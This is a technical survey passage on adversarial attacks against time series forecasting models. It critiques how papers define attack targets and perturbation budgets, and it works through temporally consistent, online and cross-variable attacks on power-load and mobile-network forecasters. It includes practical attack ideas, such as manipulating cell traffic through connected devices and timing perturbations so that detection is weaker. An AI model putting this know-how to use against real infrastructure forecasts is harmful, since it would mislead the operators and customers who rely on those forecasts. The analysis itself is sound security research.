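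Chen, Dost and colleagues (2023) set out to establish a standard experimental design for attack goals in *Targeted Attacks on Time Series Forecasting*. The attacker chooses a positive or negative direction, which sets a target value, and success is measured by the error between the forecast and that target. They tested targeted versions of FGSM and BIM and their own attack, nVITA, which changes only a few input values and needs no gradients. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that nVITA ranks candidate perturbations by absolute error when it has a target and by squared error when it does not. For a single-value forecast, both errors give the same ranking. Using two standard directions makes attacks easy to compare, but it doesn't test whether an attacker can impose a particular shape on a long forecast.

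### The true future or the clean forecast

A real attacker cannot base a target on the true future values, which are still unknown at the time of the attack. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* describes this as an obstacle to methods such as FGSM and PGD, which typically use the true values to compute gradients. But a targeted attack needs only the target $y'$, which the attacker can build from the clean forecast, as Zhang and colleagues do. Even an attacker with only query access can get the clean forecast by submitting the unmodified input once.

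The two kinds of target also differ in what an exact hit achieves. At one forecast step, let $e$ be the clean forecast's error, meaning the forecast minus the truth, and let $s$ be the shift that the attacker adds to the base. If the base is the truth, a hit leaves an error of $s$. If the base is the clean forecast, it leaves $e + s$. For example, suppose that the true value is 1.0 and the clean forecast is 1.3:

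| Target | Value | Error to the truth after an exact hit |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean forecast) | 1.30 | $+0.30$ |
| Truth plus 10% | 1.10 | $+0.10$ |
| Truth minus 10% | 0.90 | $-0.10$ |
| Clean forecast plus 10% | 1.43 | $+0.43$ |
| Clean forecast minus 10% | 1.17 | $+0.17$ |

Three of the four hits make the forecast more accurate. With a truth-based target, this happens whenever $|s| < |e|$, in either direction. With a forecast-based target, it happens only if the attack moves the forecast toward the true value by less than twice the existing error.

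A hit on a forecast-based target therefore shows exactly how much the attacker changed the forecast that the victim would otherwise have seen. Hitting a truth-based target shows only how far the attacked forecast is from what happened, and the clean forecast may have been further away. Some attackers do care about the truth, such as a trader who profits only if the forecast exceeds actual demand. Since they don't know the true values when they attack, they would have to use their own best forecast instead, and the result would depend on how good that forecast is.

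### When a successful attack improves the forecast

Fre-CW's targeted experiments show how much the choice of target matters. The target is the true future $y$ plus 10% of its absolute value. Feng and colleagues do not report the error between the attacked forecast and the truth, but an upper bound on it can be calculated from their tables.

On ETTh2 with PatchTST, the clean forecast has an MAE of 0.336 to the truth, according to the table of non-targeted results. After the targeted attack, the forecast has an MAE of 0.250 to the target. The target itself differs from the truth by $0.1\,m$ on average, where $m$ is the mean absolute value of the standardised true future. By the triangle inequality, the error to the truth cannot exceed the sum of the two distances:

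$$\mathrm{MAE}(\hat y_{\text{adv}}, y) \;\le\; \mathrm{MAE}(\hat y_{\text{adv}}, y') + \mathrm{MAE}(y', y) \;=\; 0.250 + 0.1\,m.$$

Here $\hat y_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked forecast. Whenever $m$ is below 0.86, the right-hand side is below 0.336 and the attacked forecast is more accurate than the clean one.

Feng and colleagues do not give $m$, but standardisation keeps it at or below 1 on the training data, and it would be about 0.80 there for a normal distribution. It may differ in the test period, since a series can drift away from its training mean. The margin is wider for squared errors. The MSE was 0.274 between the clean forecast and the truth and 0.156 between the attacked forecast and the target. Taking square roots and applying the same inequality shows that the attacked forecast also has a lower MSE to the truth than the clean forecast if the root mean square of the true values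 is below 1.28, and this root mean square is exactly 1 on the training data.

With $m = 0.8$, the attacked forecast's MAE to the truth would be somewhere between 0.17 and 0.33. The reason is visible in the distance that the attack tries to close:

$$y' - \hat y = (y - \hat y) + 0.1\,|y|.$$

The first term corrects the model's own errors and has an average size of 0.336. The second is the attacker's shift, with an average size of about 0.08. Most of the change the attack aims for therefore moves the forecast toward the true values. An attack that hit the target exactly would leave an MAE of about 0.08, less than a quarter of the clean forecast's error. A defender can't use this to improve forecasts, because computing the perturbation requires the future values.

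The same calculation is less conclusive elsewhere:

| Dataset (PatchTST) | Attack | MAE to target after attack | More accurate than clean if $m$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | PGD | 0.294 | 0.42 |
| ETTh2 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.263 | 0.73 |
| ETTh2 | Fre-CW | 0.250 | 0.86 |
| ETTh1 | Fre-CW | 0.340 | 0.65 |
| ETTm1 | Fre-CW | 0.198 | 0.80 |

For ETTm1, Feng and colleagues report the clean forecast's error to the target but not to the truth, so the threshold for that dataset comes from applying the triangle inequality a second time, to the clean forecast. If $m$ is above a threshold, the attack may still have improved the forecast, because the inequality gives only a worst-case bound. On ETTh2, attacks that came closer to the target meet the condition more easily.

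These results still allow a comparison between optimisers, since every attack had the same target, but they are poor evidence of harm. The non-targeted attacks showed that PatchTST is vulnerable on ETTh2, but the targeted attack may well have given the user a better forecast. With $m = 0.8$, the shift would have to exceed 42% of the absolute value before a forecast that matched the target exactly was less accurate than the clean forecast. Feng and colleagues could also have kept the 10% shift and applied it to the clean forecast, or reported the error relative to the true values alongside the error relative to the target.

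### Whole shapes and local changes

Zhang and colleagues' forecast-based targets allow a comparison of target types on pretrained forecasters. Each score below is again the share of the clean forecast's distance to the target that the attack removed, and is negative if the forecast ended further away. The scores are averaged over eight datasets and 16 budgets (four sizes of change combined with four fractions of the window). SimBA, which does not use gradients, tries random changes and keeps those that bring the forecast closer to the target. Zhang and colleagues could not run PGD on Chronos and TabPFN-TS because they treat both models as converting values into discrete categories.

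| Attack and model | Flip | Halving | Doubling | Drift, $\beta = 0.05$ | Drift, $\beta = 0.1$ | Offset, last half | Offset, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, TimesFM | 0.578 | 0.697 | 0.618 | 0.775 | 0.796 | 0.465 | 0.294 |
| PGD, Moirai | 0.475 | 0.595 | 0.323 | 0.604 | 0.637 | 0.117 | 0.013 |
| PGD, TimeMoE | 0.225 | −0.131 | −0.021 | 0.145 | 0.124 | −1.537 | −3.755 |
| PGD, UniTS | 0.447 | −0.757 | −0.007 | −0.172 | 0.091 | −2.610 | −6.162 |
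| SimBA, TimesFM | 0.418 | 0.607 | 0.510 | 0.634 | 0.590 | 0.193 | −0.100 |
| SimBA, Moirai | 0.178 | 0.159 | 0.021 | 0.294 | 0.251 | −0.252 | −0.364 |
| SimBA, TimeMoE | 0.416 | 0.599 | 0.379 | 0.538 | 0.460 | −0.193 | −0.899 |
| SimBA, UniTS | 0.137 | −0.397 | −0.398 | −0.100 | 0.035 | −2.260 | −5.066 |
| SimBA, Chronos | 0.055 | −0.138 | −0.157 | 0.023 | 0.059 | −0.492 | −0.611 |
| SimBA, TabPFN-TS | 0.365 | 0.688 | 0.476 | 0.484 | 0.486 | −0.152 | −1.068 |

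In each row, every whole-shape target scores better than any local one. Offsets at the start and end of the horizon gave similar results.

A model's score can depend heavily on the attack. PGD moved TimeMoE's forecast away from the halved target, but SimBA reduced its distance from that target by 60%. Testing with PGD alone would therefore make TimeMoE seem resistant to this target when it is not.

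The scores also don't show how far the forecast moved in absolute terms. The initial distance to the target is 2 times the forecast's mean absolute value for a flip and 0.5 times for halving. On TimesFM, PGD removed only 58% of the distance for the flip, compared with 70% for halving, but the absolute reduction was about three times as large for the flip.

Local offsets have the opposite problem. If the attacker wants a quarter of the horizon to rise by $\delta$, the starting distance is only $\delta/4$. An attack that achieves this rise exactly but disturbs the other steps by $u$ on average scores $1 - 3u/\delta$, so the score falls to zero when $u$ is a third of $\delta$. If the offset covers half the horizon, the score is $1 - u/\delta$.

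This could account for much of the difference between quarters and halves. If the offset was the same size in both tests, UniTS's forecast after PGD was about $1.8\,\delta$ from the target in both cases, and TimeMoE's was $1.2\,\delta$ or $1.3\,\delta$ away. PGD did not bring either model's forecast closer to the half-horizon target than to the quarter-horizon target in absolute terms, but the forecast started twice as far from the half-horizon target.

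SimBA's lowest scores are hard to reconcile with how the attack works. It keeps a change only if the loss improves, so if it minimised the MAE, its score could not be negative for a deterministic model. If it minimised the MSE, the MAE could rise, but with a constant offset across a quarter of the horizon it could at most double, for a score of $-1$. Its score on UniTS was $-5.1$, so either the offset varied widely within the segment or the implementation differed from the description.

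The best evidence that local changes are harder to produce comes from PGD on TimesFM and Moirai, where the attack made progress toward every target. On Moirai, as on TimesFM, PGD came closer to whole-shape targets than to local ones. It closed 32% to 64% of the distance to whole shapes, 12% to 19% for half-horizon offsets and 1% to 5% for quarter-horizon offsets. However, unintended changes elsewhere in the horizon lower the scores for local targets more than those for whole shapes.

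Non-targeted attacks kept getting stronger as the perturbation budget grew, while targeted attacks levelled off and sometimes got worse. Some levelling off is unavoidable, because a targeted attack can't do more than close the whole distance between the forecast and the target. An attacker can avoid the declines by also running the attack with several smaller budgets and keeping the perturbation that brings the forecast closest to the target.

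## Limits on the perturbation: size, sparsity and consistency over time

The budget $\varepsilon$ is meant to keep a perturbation too small to notice, but papers measure it on different scales, so the same number can allow very different changes. A limit on size also permits perturbations that are impossible to apply to a real series, because they require one reading to have several values at once.

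### What the same budget allows

Papers scale the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ differently. Feng and colleagues let each value in the standardised data change by up to 0.25, a quarter of a training standard deviation. Su and colleagues let each value change by up to 10%. Zhang and colleagues multiply $\varepsilon$ by the variance of the input window. Other papers scale the data to run from 0 to 1 before training, so their $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the data's range.

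Suppose a transformer's oil temperature had a mean of 20 °C in the training period, a standard deviation of 8 °C, a minimum of 0 °C and a maximum of 40 °C. The current window holds four readings with a variance of 35. The table shows how far each reading may move, in degrees Celsius, when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Meaning of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 12 °C | 16 °C | 20 °C | 28 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
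| 0.1 training standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| L2 norm of 0.1 on standardised data, spread evenly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10% of the reading in °C | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 10% of the standardised value | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 times the window's variance in °C | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 times the variance of the standardised window | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 10% of the training range | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

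The third reading may move by 4 °C under one definition and not at all under another.

A perturbation limit set as a percentage of the reading depends on where the scale places zero. Ten per cent of 20 °C is 2 degrees, but ten per cent of the same temperature in kelvin (293 K) is 29 degrees. Su and colleagues report errors on standardised data and define the limit as a share of the "original magnitude", which could mean either the raw reading or the standardised one. For an electricity customer whose load varies little around a high average, ten per cent of the raw reading could exceed one standard deviation. Their printed update formula also multiplies the sign of the gradient by the reading instead of its absolute value. A negative reading would then move in the direction that reduces the error, so either the perturbed data were non-negative or the code differs from the formula.

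A variance budget depends on the unit, because variance is in squared units. If the same temperatures were in Fahrenheit, the limit in the fifth row would rise from 3.5 °C to the equivalent of 6.3 °C. A limit based on the standard deviation would not change. The two limits are equal if the window has unit variance. Zhang and colleagues probably used scaled data, because their PGD took 300 steps of 0.05, which can move a value by at most 15, and this would be negligible on raw counts such as daily births.

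Readers could compare budgets more easily if every paper also gave the average size of its perturbations in training standard deviations.

### How many steps may change

Zhang and colleagues combine a limit on each change with a limit on how many steps change:

$$\mathcal{S} = \{\,\delta : \|\delta\|_0 \le rL,\; \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

With their usual window of 128 steps and $r = 0.25$, the attacker may alter 32 values. Finding the best 32 would take too long, so they alter the last 32. To justify this choice, they computed the gradient of the attack's objective for many windows and marked the 25 inputs with the largest gradient values in each. Most were close to the end of the window. Moirai, one of the pretrained forecasters, was also sensitive to inputs at certain fixed positions, perhaps because it reads the series in patches.

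When the limit is a share of the time steps, a longer window lets the attacker alter more values. With the share set to $r = 0.5$, lengthening the window from 128 to 512 steps increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold. Zhang and colleagues conclude that long contexts amplify attacks, but the attacker could also change 256 values instead of 64. To separate the two effects, they would have to keep the number of altered values fixed.

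Su and colleagues seem to find the opposite. When they lengthened the window from 48 to 120 steps, SegRNN, a recurrent model, forecast more accurately under attack. They infer that longer windows make attacks harder. But longer windows generally improve clean forecasts too, so a lower error under attack does not show that the attack added less error.

Other attacks choose individual time steps to perturb. *Small perturbations are enough*, by Su and colleagues, describes AAIM (Adversarial Attack with Importance Measuring). AAIM first computes a perturbation for the whole window with ATSG, the version of FGSM that uses absolute error. It then masks time steps to score each one's importance, keeps the perturbation at the highest-scoring steps and restores the original values at the rest.

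Masking can pick the wrong time steps to attack. If masking means setting a value to zero, then masking a value with weight $w$ in a linear model changes the forecast by $w$ times the value, whereas a perturbation of fixed size $\varepsilon$ changes it by $w\varepsilon$. A heavily weighted value near zero therefore looks unimportant under masking, although it would be a good place to attack. Masking and perturbation rank the time steps in the same order if the budget is a percentage of each value.

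In multivariate data an attacker can also limit how many series to alter, as in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022).

### Similarity and smoothness

Two other approaches try to preserve the look of the series. Shen and Li's Temporal Characteristics-based Attack (TCA) modifies the clipping step of BIM using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the clean and perturbed windows treated as vectors. According to Su and colleagues, TCA compares three candidates after each update: the window with $\varepsilon$ added, with $\varepsilon$ subtracted, and with the current perturbation. It keeps the one most similar to the clean window.

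The other approach penalises jumps in the perturbation. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues developed it for classifiers in *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks* by adding a smoothness penalty to BIM. A simple way to measure roughness is to add up the squared differences between neighbouring entries of $\delta$.

These measures can disagree, as four perturbations of the invented window $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ show. The largest change is 0.4 in every case.

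| Perturbation | Steps changed | Cosine similarity | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4)$ | 4 | 0.9986 | 0 |
| $(0.4, -0.4, 0.4, -0.4)$ | 4 | 0.9893 | 1.92 |
| $(0, 0, 0.4, 0)$ | 1 | 0.9983 | 0.32 |
| $(0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4)$ | 4 | 1 | 0.03 |

An L-infinity limit does not distinguish between the four perturbations. The single spike scores best on the number of time steps changed, the constant shift scores best on roughness, and the last perturbation, which enlarges every value by 10%, scores best on cosine similarity. Only the zigzag scores badly on all three.

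Cosine similarity is an odd choice for hiding an attack because it doesn't depend on scale or on the order of the time steps. Doubling every reading gives a perfect score, and rearranging the time steps of both windows in the same way leaves the score unchanged. The TCA rule, as printed, also doesn't enforce the size limit, since it keeps the current perturbation, however large, whenever it has the highest similarity among the candidates.

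Su and colleagues used ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ in their experiments, so the perturbation could not exceed the budget anyway. Their reported results for TCA and ATSG on the Traffic data are identical in both the white-box and transfer settings, so the similarity rule apparently made no difference there.

None of these measures shows whether a monitoring system would notice the attack. *Small perturbations are enough* infers stealth from size, reporting that AAIM needs much smaller perturbations than earlier attacks. Su and colleagues judge stealth from plots, and neither they nor Feng and colleagues tried a detector. *TSFAdv* reports that existing defences are ineffective against changes to an input's frequencies, but this does not show whether a detector would spot those changes.

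### One reading in many windows

Because windows overlap, an attack that optimises each one separately may raise a reading in one window and lower the same reading in the next. This inconsistency would be easy to detect without any statistics.

Suppose a forecaster predicts the next value as 0.2 times the older reading plus 0.8 times the newer one. The reading $v_5$ is the newer input in window A and the older input in window B. The clean forecast is 0.05 too high for A and 0.10 too low for B. The gradients of the squared error with respect to $v_5$ are

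$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.08 \;\text{ for A}, \qquad 2 \times (-0.10) \times 0.2 = -0.04 \;\text{ for B}.$$

With a budget of 0.1, FGSM adds 0.1 to $v_5$ in window A and subtracts 0.1 from it in window B, but an attacker who controls the meter can report only one value for $v_5$.

Su and colleagues therefore require the perturbation to belong to the timestamp. If position $l$ of window $n$ and position $j$ of window $i$ both contain the reading $v_t$, then

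$$\delta_{n,l} = \delta_{i,j} = p_t, \qquad |p_t^d| \le \varepsilon\,|v_t^d| \;\text{ for every variable } d.$$

A temporally unified perturbation changes the value at each timestamp by the same amount in every window that contains it. This leaves the attacker with far fewer choices. For 1,000 windows of 96 steps, each starting one step after the last, separate attacks can choose 96,000 changes per variable, but a unified attack can choose only 1,095, one for each timestamp.

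Whether an attacker must keep perturbations consistent over time depends on where the tampering happens. An attacker who alters a sensor or a stored record has to keep them consistent. One who intercepts each request to a forecasting service could send different values for the same past time steps each time, and would be caught only if the service kept earlier inputs and compared them. Zhang and colleagues are referring to this kind of interception when they mention man-in-the-middle attacks. Su and colleagues overstate the case when they treat inconsistent perturbations as impractical in general.

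### Adding up gradients by timestamp

In the unified attack, the attacker looks for the $p_t$ that most increases the total loss over all windows containing $v_t$. In the example, the two gradients add up to $+0.04$, so the attacker should raise the reading. Raising it by 0.1 increases the total squared error from 0.0125 to 0.0233, while lowering it by 0.1 increases the error only to 0.0153.

Su and colleagues call their procedure the Timestamp-wise Gradient Accumulation Method (TGAM). Each iteration has three stages:

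1. Add the current perturbation series to the data and cut the result into windows.
2. Compute the gradient of the forecast error for each window, $c_n$, with one forward and one backward pass.
3. For each timestamp, add up the gradient entries that refer to it, and update $p_t$ using the sum.

Away from the two ends of the series, the sum is

$$g_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L} c_{t-l+1,\,l},$$

where the second index is the position within the window. The version they tested, MI-TGAM, passes these sums through the momentum rule of momentum FGSM. It takes ten steps, each worth 1% of the reading, within a budget of 10%.

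They also describe a single-step version, the Timestamp-wise Gradient Sign Method, which they say takes $L$ times as much computation per window as FGSM. The extra computation is avoidable because the method needs only gradients at the clean input, and one backward pass per window gives these for every position at once. The first iteration of TGAM computes them this way.

### Results with consistent perturbations

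Su and colleagues attacked SegRNN, TimesNet, iTransformer and the fully connected model FreTS on ETTh1, Electricity and Traffic, with a lookback and horizon of 96 steps each. The table shows the percentage increase in MSE, averaged over the four models for white-box attacks and over the twelve surrogate-victim pairs for transfer attacks.

| Attack | ETTh1, white-box | Electricity, white-box | Traffic, white-box | ETTh1, transfer | Electricity, transfer | Traffic, transfer |
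|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.1 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 4.28 | 4.39 | 0.58 |
| BIM | 6.3 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 4.21 | 3.72 | 0.58 |
| PGD | 4.6 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 3.10 | 2.71 | 0.12 |
| Momentum FGSM | 6.4 | 8.4 | 3.1 | 4.31 | 4.14 | 0.58 |
| ATSG | 5.7 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 4.04 | 4.07 | 0.45 |
| TCA | 5.5 | 7.0 | 2.3 | 3.59 | 2.98 | 0.45 |
| ADJM | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.96 | 1.26 | −0.52 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.9 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.95 |
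| MI-TGAM | 10.9 | 25.7 | 9.5 | 6.48 | 7.99 | 2.09 |

MI-TGAM was the strongest attack in every column. On ETTh1 it raised the average white-box MSE from 0.408 to 0.452, while momentum FGSM raised it to 0.434. The gap was smaller in MAE, which rose by 6.7% under MI-TGAM and 4.0% under momentum FGSM. The large average increase on Electricity was due in large part to iTransformer, whose MSE rose by 55.6%, while the other three models' errors rose by 15% to 24%.

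Bayesian optimisation lowered SegRNN's error on Traffic by the same 3.8% whichever of the four models it used to compute the perturbation. Either the perturbation acted like harmless noise, or the clean and attacked errors came from slightly different evaluations. In either case, changes of 3% or 4% for this model and dataset are weak evidence of how well an attack works.

Su and colleagues also varied the budget from 5% to 20% in a white-box test of SegRNN on ETTh1, and MI-TGAM's lead grew with the budget. They describe its perturbations as smoother than those of the other attacks and more similar across surrogate models, which may be why it transfers better. Both effects probably come from summing over up to 96 overlapping windows, which averages out the peculiarities of any one window.

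### Whether the other attacks had a fair chance

The other eight attacks compute a separate perturbation for each window, so Su and colleagues adapted them to the consistency rule. For each timestamp, they randomly picked one of the conflicting values from the overlapping windows.

This choice puts the other methods at a serious disadvantage. In the two-window example, it lowers the reading half the time, although raising it does more damage, judging by the gradients. It also breaks up each window's perturbation. The changes to 96 neighbouring readings may come from 96 different windows, so they no longer combine to shift any one forecast.

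On Traffic with TimesNet, resolving conflicts by random choice cut FGSM's increase in MSE from 85.88% to 3.8%. MI-TGAM raised MSE by 15.5% under the same consistency rule. The rule therefore need not reduce the increase below 15.5%, and FGSM's further drop to 3.8% is due to how the conflicts were resolved.

An obvious alternative would have been to add up the windows' gradients before taking the sign. For FGSM, this gives the single-step version of Su and colleagues' method. In their test on SegRNN and ETTh1, one iteration came close to the best result, so momentum and repeated steps contributed little. The benchmark is good evidence that accumulating gradients works better than choosing at random, but it provides little evidence of how MI-TGAM compares with other ways of optimising one shared perturbation series, such as PGD with longer steps or Adam applied to the total loss.

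A real attacker wouldn't select a perturbation at random either. A meter reports each reading once, and at that moment only one window contains it. The attacker would have to use the perturbation computed for that window, where the reading is the newest value.

MI-TGAM can't perturb a reading as it arrives, because the attack depends on later readings. The last input window containing a reading ends 95 steps after it, and the forecast from that window covers another 96 steps. To choose one change, the attack uses data from up to 191 steps ahead, almost eight days for hourly readings. Its perturbations are consistent, but only someone who already has the whole series can compute them.

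### Attacking while the data arrive

In *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil list three restrictions on a live attack: input windows overlap, past observations can't be altered, and future observations are unknown. Su and colleagues' method accounts for the overlap but assumes that future observations are known.

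*INTARG* covers attacks during live operation and focuses on when to attack. The victim model is a small convolutional network that forecasts power use one step ahead. The system keeps only a rolling buffer of recent data, trains the network on the first 75% of the initial buffer, and uses the remaining 25% to calibrate prediction intervals. These intervals come from conformalised quantile regression, which predicts a lower and an upper quantile, then widens the interval between them until it covers the desired share of the calibration data.

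At every step, a white-box attacker compares the width of the current interval, $W_t$, with a threshold, $T_t$, based on recent widths. To alter about 10% of steps, the attacker sets $T_t$ to the 90th percentile of those widths. When $W_t \ge T_t$, the attacker perturbs the input with FGSM, BIM or a version with Nesterov momentum. Otherwise the input stays unchanged.

The experiments used about two million readings taken at one-minute intervals from one household, and Pecan Street data from 25 homes in the Austin area. The baseline attack altered a similar share of steps without using the intervals. The table gives the RMSE for the smallest and largest budgets, calculated only on attacked steps and on data scaled from 0 to 1. The last two columns give a detector's F1-scores at the smallest budget.

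| Data and attack | *INTARG* RMSE, $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 | *INTARG* RMSE, $\varepsilon$ = 0.15 | Baseline RMSE, $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 | Baseline RMSE, $\varepsilon$ = 0.15 | *INTARG* F1 | Baseline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, FGSM | 0.253 | 0.297 | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.165 | 0.369 |
| Household, BIM | 0.280 | 0.310 | 0.129 | 0.287 | 0.248 | 0.434 |
| Household, Nesterov | 0.295 | 0.393 | 0.262 | 0.348 | 0.018 | 0.581 |
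| Pecan Street, FGSM | 0.230 | 0.257 | 0.098 | 0.161 | 0.226 | 0.279 |
| Pecan Street, BIM | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.232 | 0.261 |
| Pecan Street, Nesterov | 0.242 | 0.290 | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.231 | 0.244 |

The paper's headline factors, 2.17 on the household data and 2.42 on Pecan Street, compare *INTARG* with the baseline attack, not with the clean error.

That omission matters because forecasts at the wide-interval steps may have been poor before the attack, and the effect of the budget suggests that they were. On Pecan Street, tripling the budget for FGSM added 0.027 to *INTARG*'s RMSE and 0.063 to the baseline's. If RMSE rises linearly with the budget, it would be about 0.22 at a budget of zero on the steps *INTARG* chose and about 0.07 on the baseline's. The relation may not be linear, but in five of the six comparisons a larger budget raised the baseline's error more than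 *INTARG*'s. The selection rule seems to find steps that are hard to forecast, which aren't necessarily the steps where an attack does the most harm.

*INTARG* tested a detector that separates attacked inputs from clean ones using local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how samples cluster in the network's internal representation. The F1-score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that the detector finds. The detector scored lower on *INTARG*'s attacks than on the baseline's in every comparison in the table, though only slightly on Pecan Street with Nesterov momentum. If 10% of inputs are attacked, a detector that flags everything scores 0.18, so most of the scores on *INTARG*'s attacks are close to those of a useless detector. A defender who knew the rule could do better by computing the same intervals and checking the widest 10%.

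The description of *INTARG* does not explain how, or how far, the method respects the other restrictions. A gradient step that alters the whole window would change past values, and computing the error gradient requires the next value, which is not yet known.

### One altered value at a time

Miermont and colleagues designed their attack around all three restrictions. The target is DeepCog, a convolutional network that forecasts how much capacity a mobile network should reserve. Reserving too little breaks the operator's service agreements, and reserving too much wastes resources. With the settings used in the experiments, the cost is

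$$c(z) = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.1z & z \le 0\\ 1 - 10z & 0 < z \le 0.1\\ z - 0.1 & z > 0.1 \end{cases}$$

where $z$ is the reserved capacity minus the actual demand, on data scaled by the range of the training period. A shortfall costs about 1. The cost drops to zero when capacity exceeds demand by 0.1, and then rises slowly.

The attacker can change only the newest reading. At each step, the attacker predicts the next traffic value, queries the target with the reading unchanged, raised by $\varepsilon$ and lowered by $\varepsilon$, and uses whichever version gives the highest expected cost. This method needs no gradients. Miermont and colleagues suggest that an attacker could measure traffic by listening to unencrypted control channels, raise it by sending data from connected devices, and lower it by disconnecting devices that normally transmit constantly.

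The best direction for the attack depends on how much spare capacity the forecast contains. Suppose the attacker expects demand of 0.32 and can move the forecast by 0.07 either way. If the clean forecast is 0.40, lowering it to 0.33 raises the cost from 0.2 to 0.9, whereas raising it to 0.47 reduces the cost to 0.05. If the clean forecast is 0.60, the attacker cannot cause a shortfall and does better by raising the forecast to waste more capacity.

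The main experiment used traffic from 25 central areas of Milan, recorded in ten-minute intervals. Each model read six past values and predicted the next one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, or 10% of peak traffic, an attacker with fairly accurate traffic predictions raised the average cost from 0.13 to 0.31, about 2.38 times as high. The share of forecasts that broke service agreements rose from 2.9% to 10.5%. An attacker who knew the true next value could have raised the cost to about 3.1 times its clean level. Less accurate predictions weakened the attack, but it was still more effective than raising or lowering the reading at random.

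On a second dataset, from 30 5G base stations, the same settings raised the cost only from 0.13 to 0.23. The forecasts moved by similar amounts, 17% on average compared with 21% in Milan. The cost rose more in Milan mainly because more of the clean forecasts there were just above actual demand, so a small decrease turned them into shortfalls. MAE and MSE would have hidden this because they treat a forecast below demand the same as one an equal distance above it.

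The damage faded quickly after the attack stopped. It was largest on the next forecast, still clear on the one after, and then declined as the altered readings left the six-step window. Retraining models on attacked data did less harm when the changes were well aimed than when they were random. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, random changes raised the retrained models' cost on clean data by 0.25, compared with 0.02 for the attack with fairly accurate predictions, so an attacker who wants lasting harm might do better with random changes.

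Miermont and colleagues simulated the attacker's traffic predictions by adding zero-mean random noise to the true next value, choosing the amount of noise to match the accuracy of published forecasters. They acknowledge that, because these estimates are unbiased, the results are an upper bound for a given accuracy. Real predictions are also limited because a model trained on the same traffic as the target is likely to miss the same unexpected changes. If neither model predicts a sudden rise in demand, the attacker sees no shortfall to exploit and may push the forecast up, which would help the operator.

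## Attacking one series through others, and attacking probabilistic forecasts

An attacker may be able to change some variables in a multivariate series but want to change the forecast of others. For example, a utility might guard its load meters closely but take temperature readings from a public feed.

Whether this works depends on how the forecaster combines its variables. For a linear model, let $W_{ij}$ be the matrix that maps the past of variable $j$ to the forecast of variable $i$. If the attacker adds $\delta^j$ to the past of each variable $j$, the forecast of variable $i$ changes by

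$$\sum_{j} W_{ij}\,\delta^j.$$

A model that treats each variable separately has $W_{ij} = 0$ for $i \neq j$, so altering the other series has no effect on forecast $i$. PatchTST and DLinear work this way, so Feng and colleagues could not have found a cross-variable attack in their experiments on these models. iTransformer applies attention across variables and can be attacked through other series.

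Reversible instance normalisation limits such an attack because a constant shift in series $j$ changes only the forecast of series $j$. To affect any other forecast, the attacker has to change the shape of series $j$.

Some current pretrained forecasters also combine information across series. *Chronos-2* (2026) describes a model that alternates between attention over time within each series and attention across a group of series. The group may be all the variables of a dataset, a target with its covariates (related inputs such as weather), or a single series. Putting every series in its own group would prevent changes to one series from affecting the forecast of another.

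Blocking attacks through other series by processing each series separately need not make forecasts less accurate. *Hyperbolic Time Series Forecasting with Learnable Decomposition and Manifold Dynamics* (2026) compares separate and mixed processing in one model on three datasets. Separate processing had the lower MSE in 20 of 24 comparisons, though other architectures may benefit more from mixing.

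Treating load series separately doesn't protect a forecast if the attacker can change a covariate that the model still uses. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) studies such attacks on the load forecasts that operators use to restore power after an outage. The attacker alters only the weather inputs, which the paper describes as more vulnerable than the others.

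### Selecting which series to alter

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, by Liu, Park and colleagues, presented an attack in 2023 that leaves the target series untouched and alters only a few others. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of target series, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\chi(z)] - t_{\text{adv}}\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta,\;\; s(\delta) \le \kappa,\;\; \delta^{\mathcal{I}} = 0.$$

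Here $z$ is a future drawn from the model's forecast distribution given the perturbed input, $\chi$ picks out the values the attacker cares about, and $t_{\text{adv}}$ is the target for their average. The number of series altered is $s(\delta)$, and $\eta$ is the budget for each reading.

The limit $\kappa$ makes the problem hard, because the attacker would have to try every possible subset of series. The deterministic version of the attack avoids this in three steps:

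1. Run PGD with no limit on the number of series.
2. Add up the absolute changes in each series outside $\mathcal{I}$.
3. Keep the changes in the $\kappa$ series with the largest totals and set all others to zero.

This shortcut weakens the attack, because PGD computes each series' perturbation on the assumption that all the others change too. Suppose three series influence the target forecast with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the attacker wants a rise of 0.42 with a budget of 1. Gradient descent reaches the target with changes of $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$. Keeping only the first change raises the forecast by 0.25, but changing that series by 0.84 would have raised it by the full 0.42. Running PGD again on the selected series would fix this. As printed, the algorithm also allows PGD to change the target series, then discards those changes.

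The learned version, which Liu and colleagues call probabilistic, trains a random perturbation generator. The generator alters series $i$ with probability

$$r_i = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{d}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j \gamma_j}},$$

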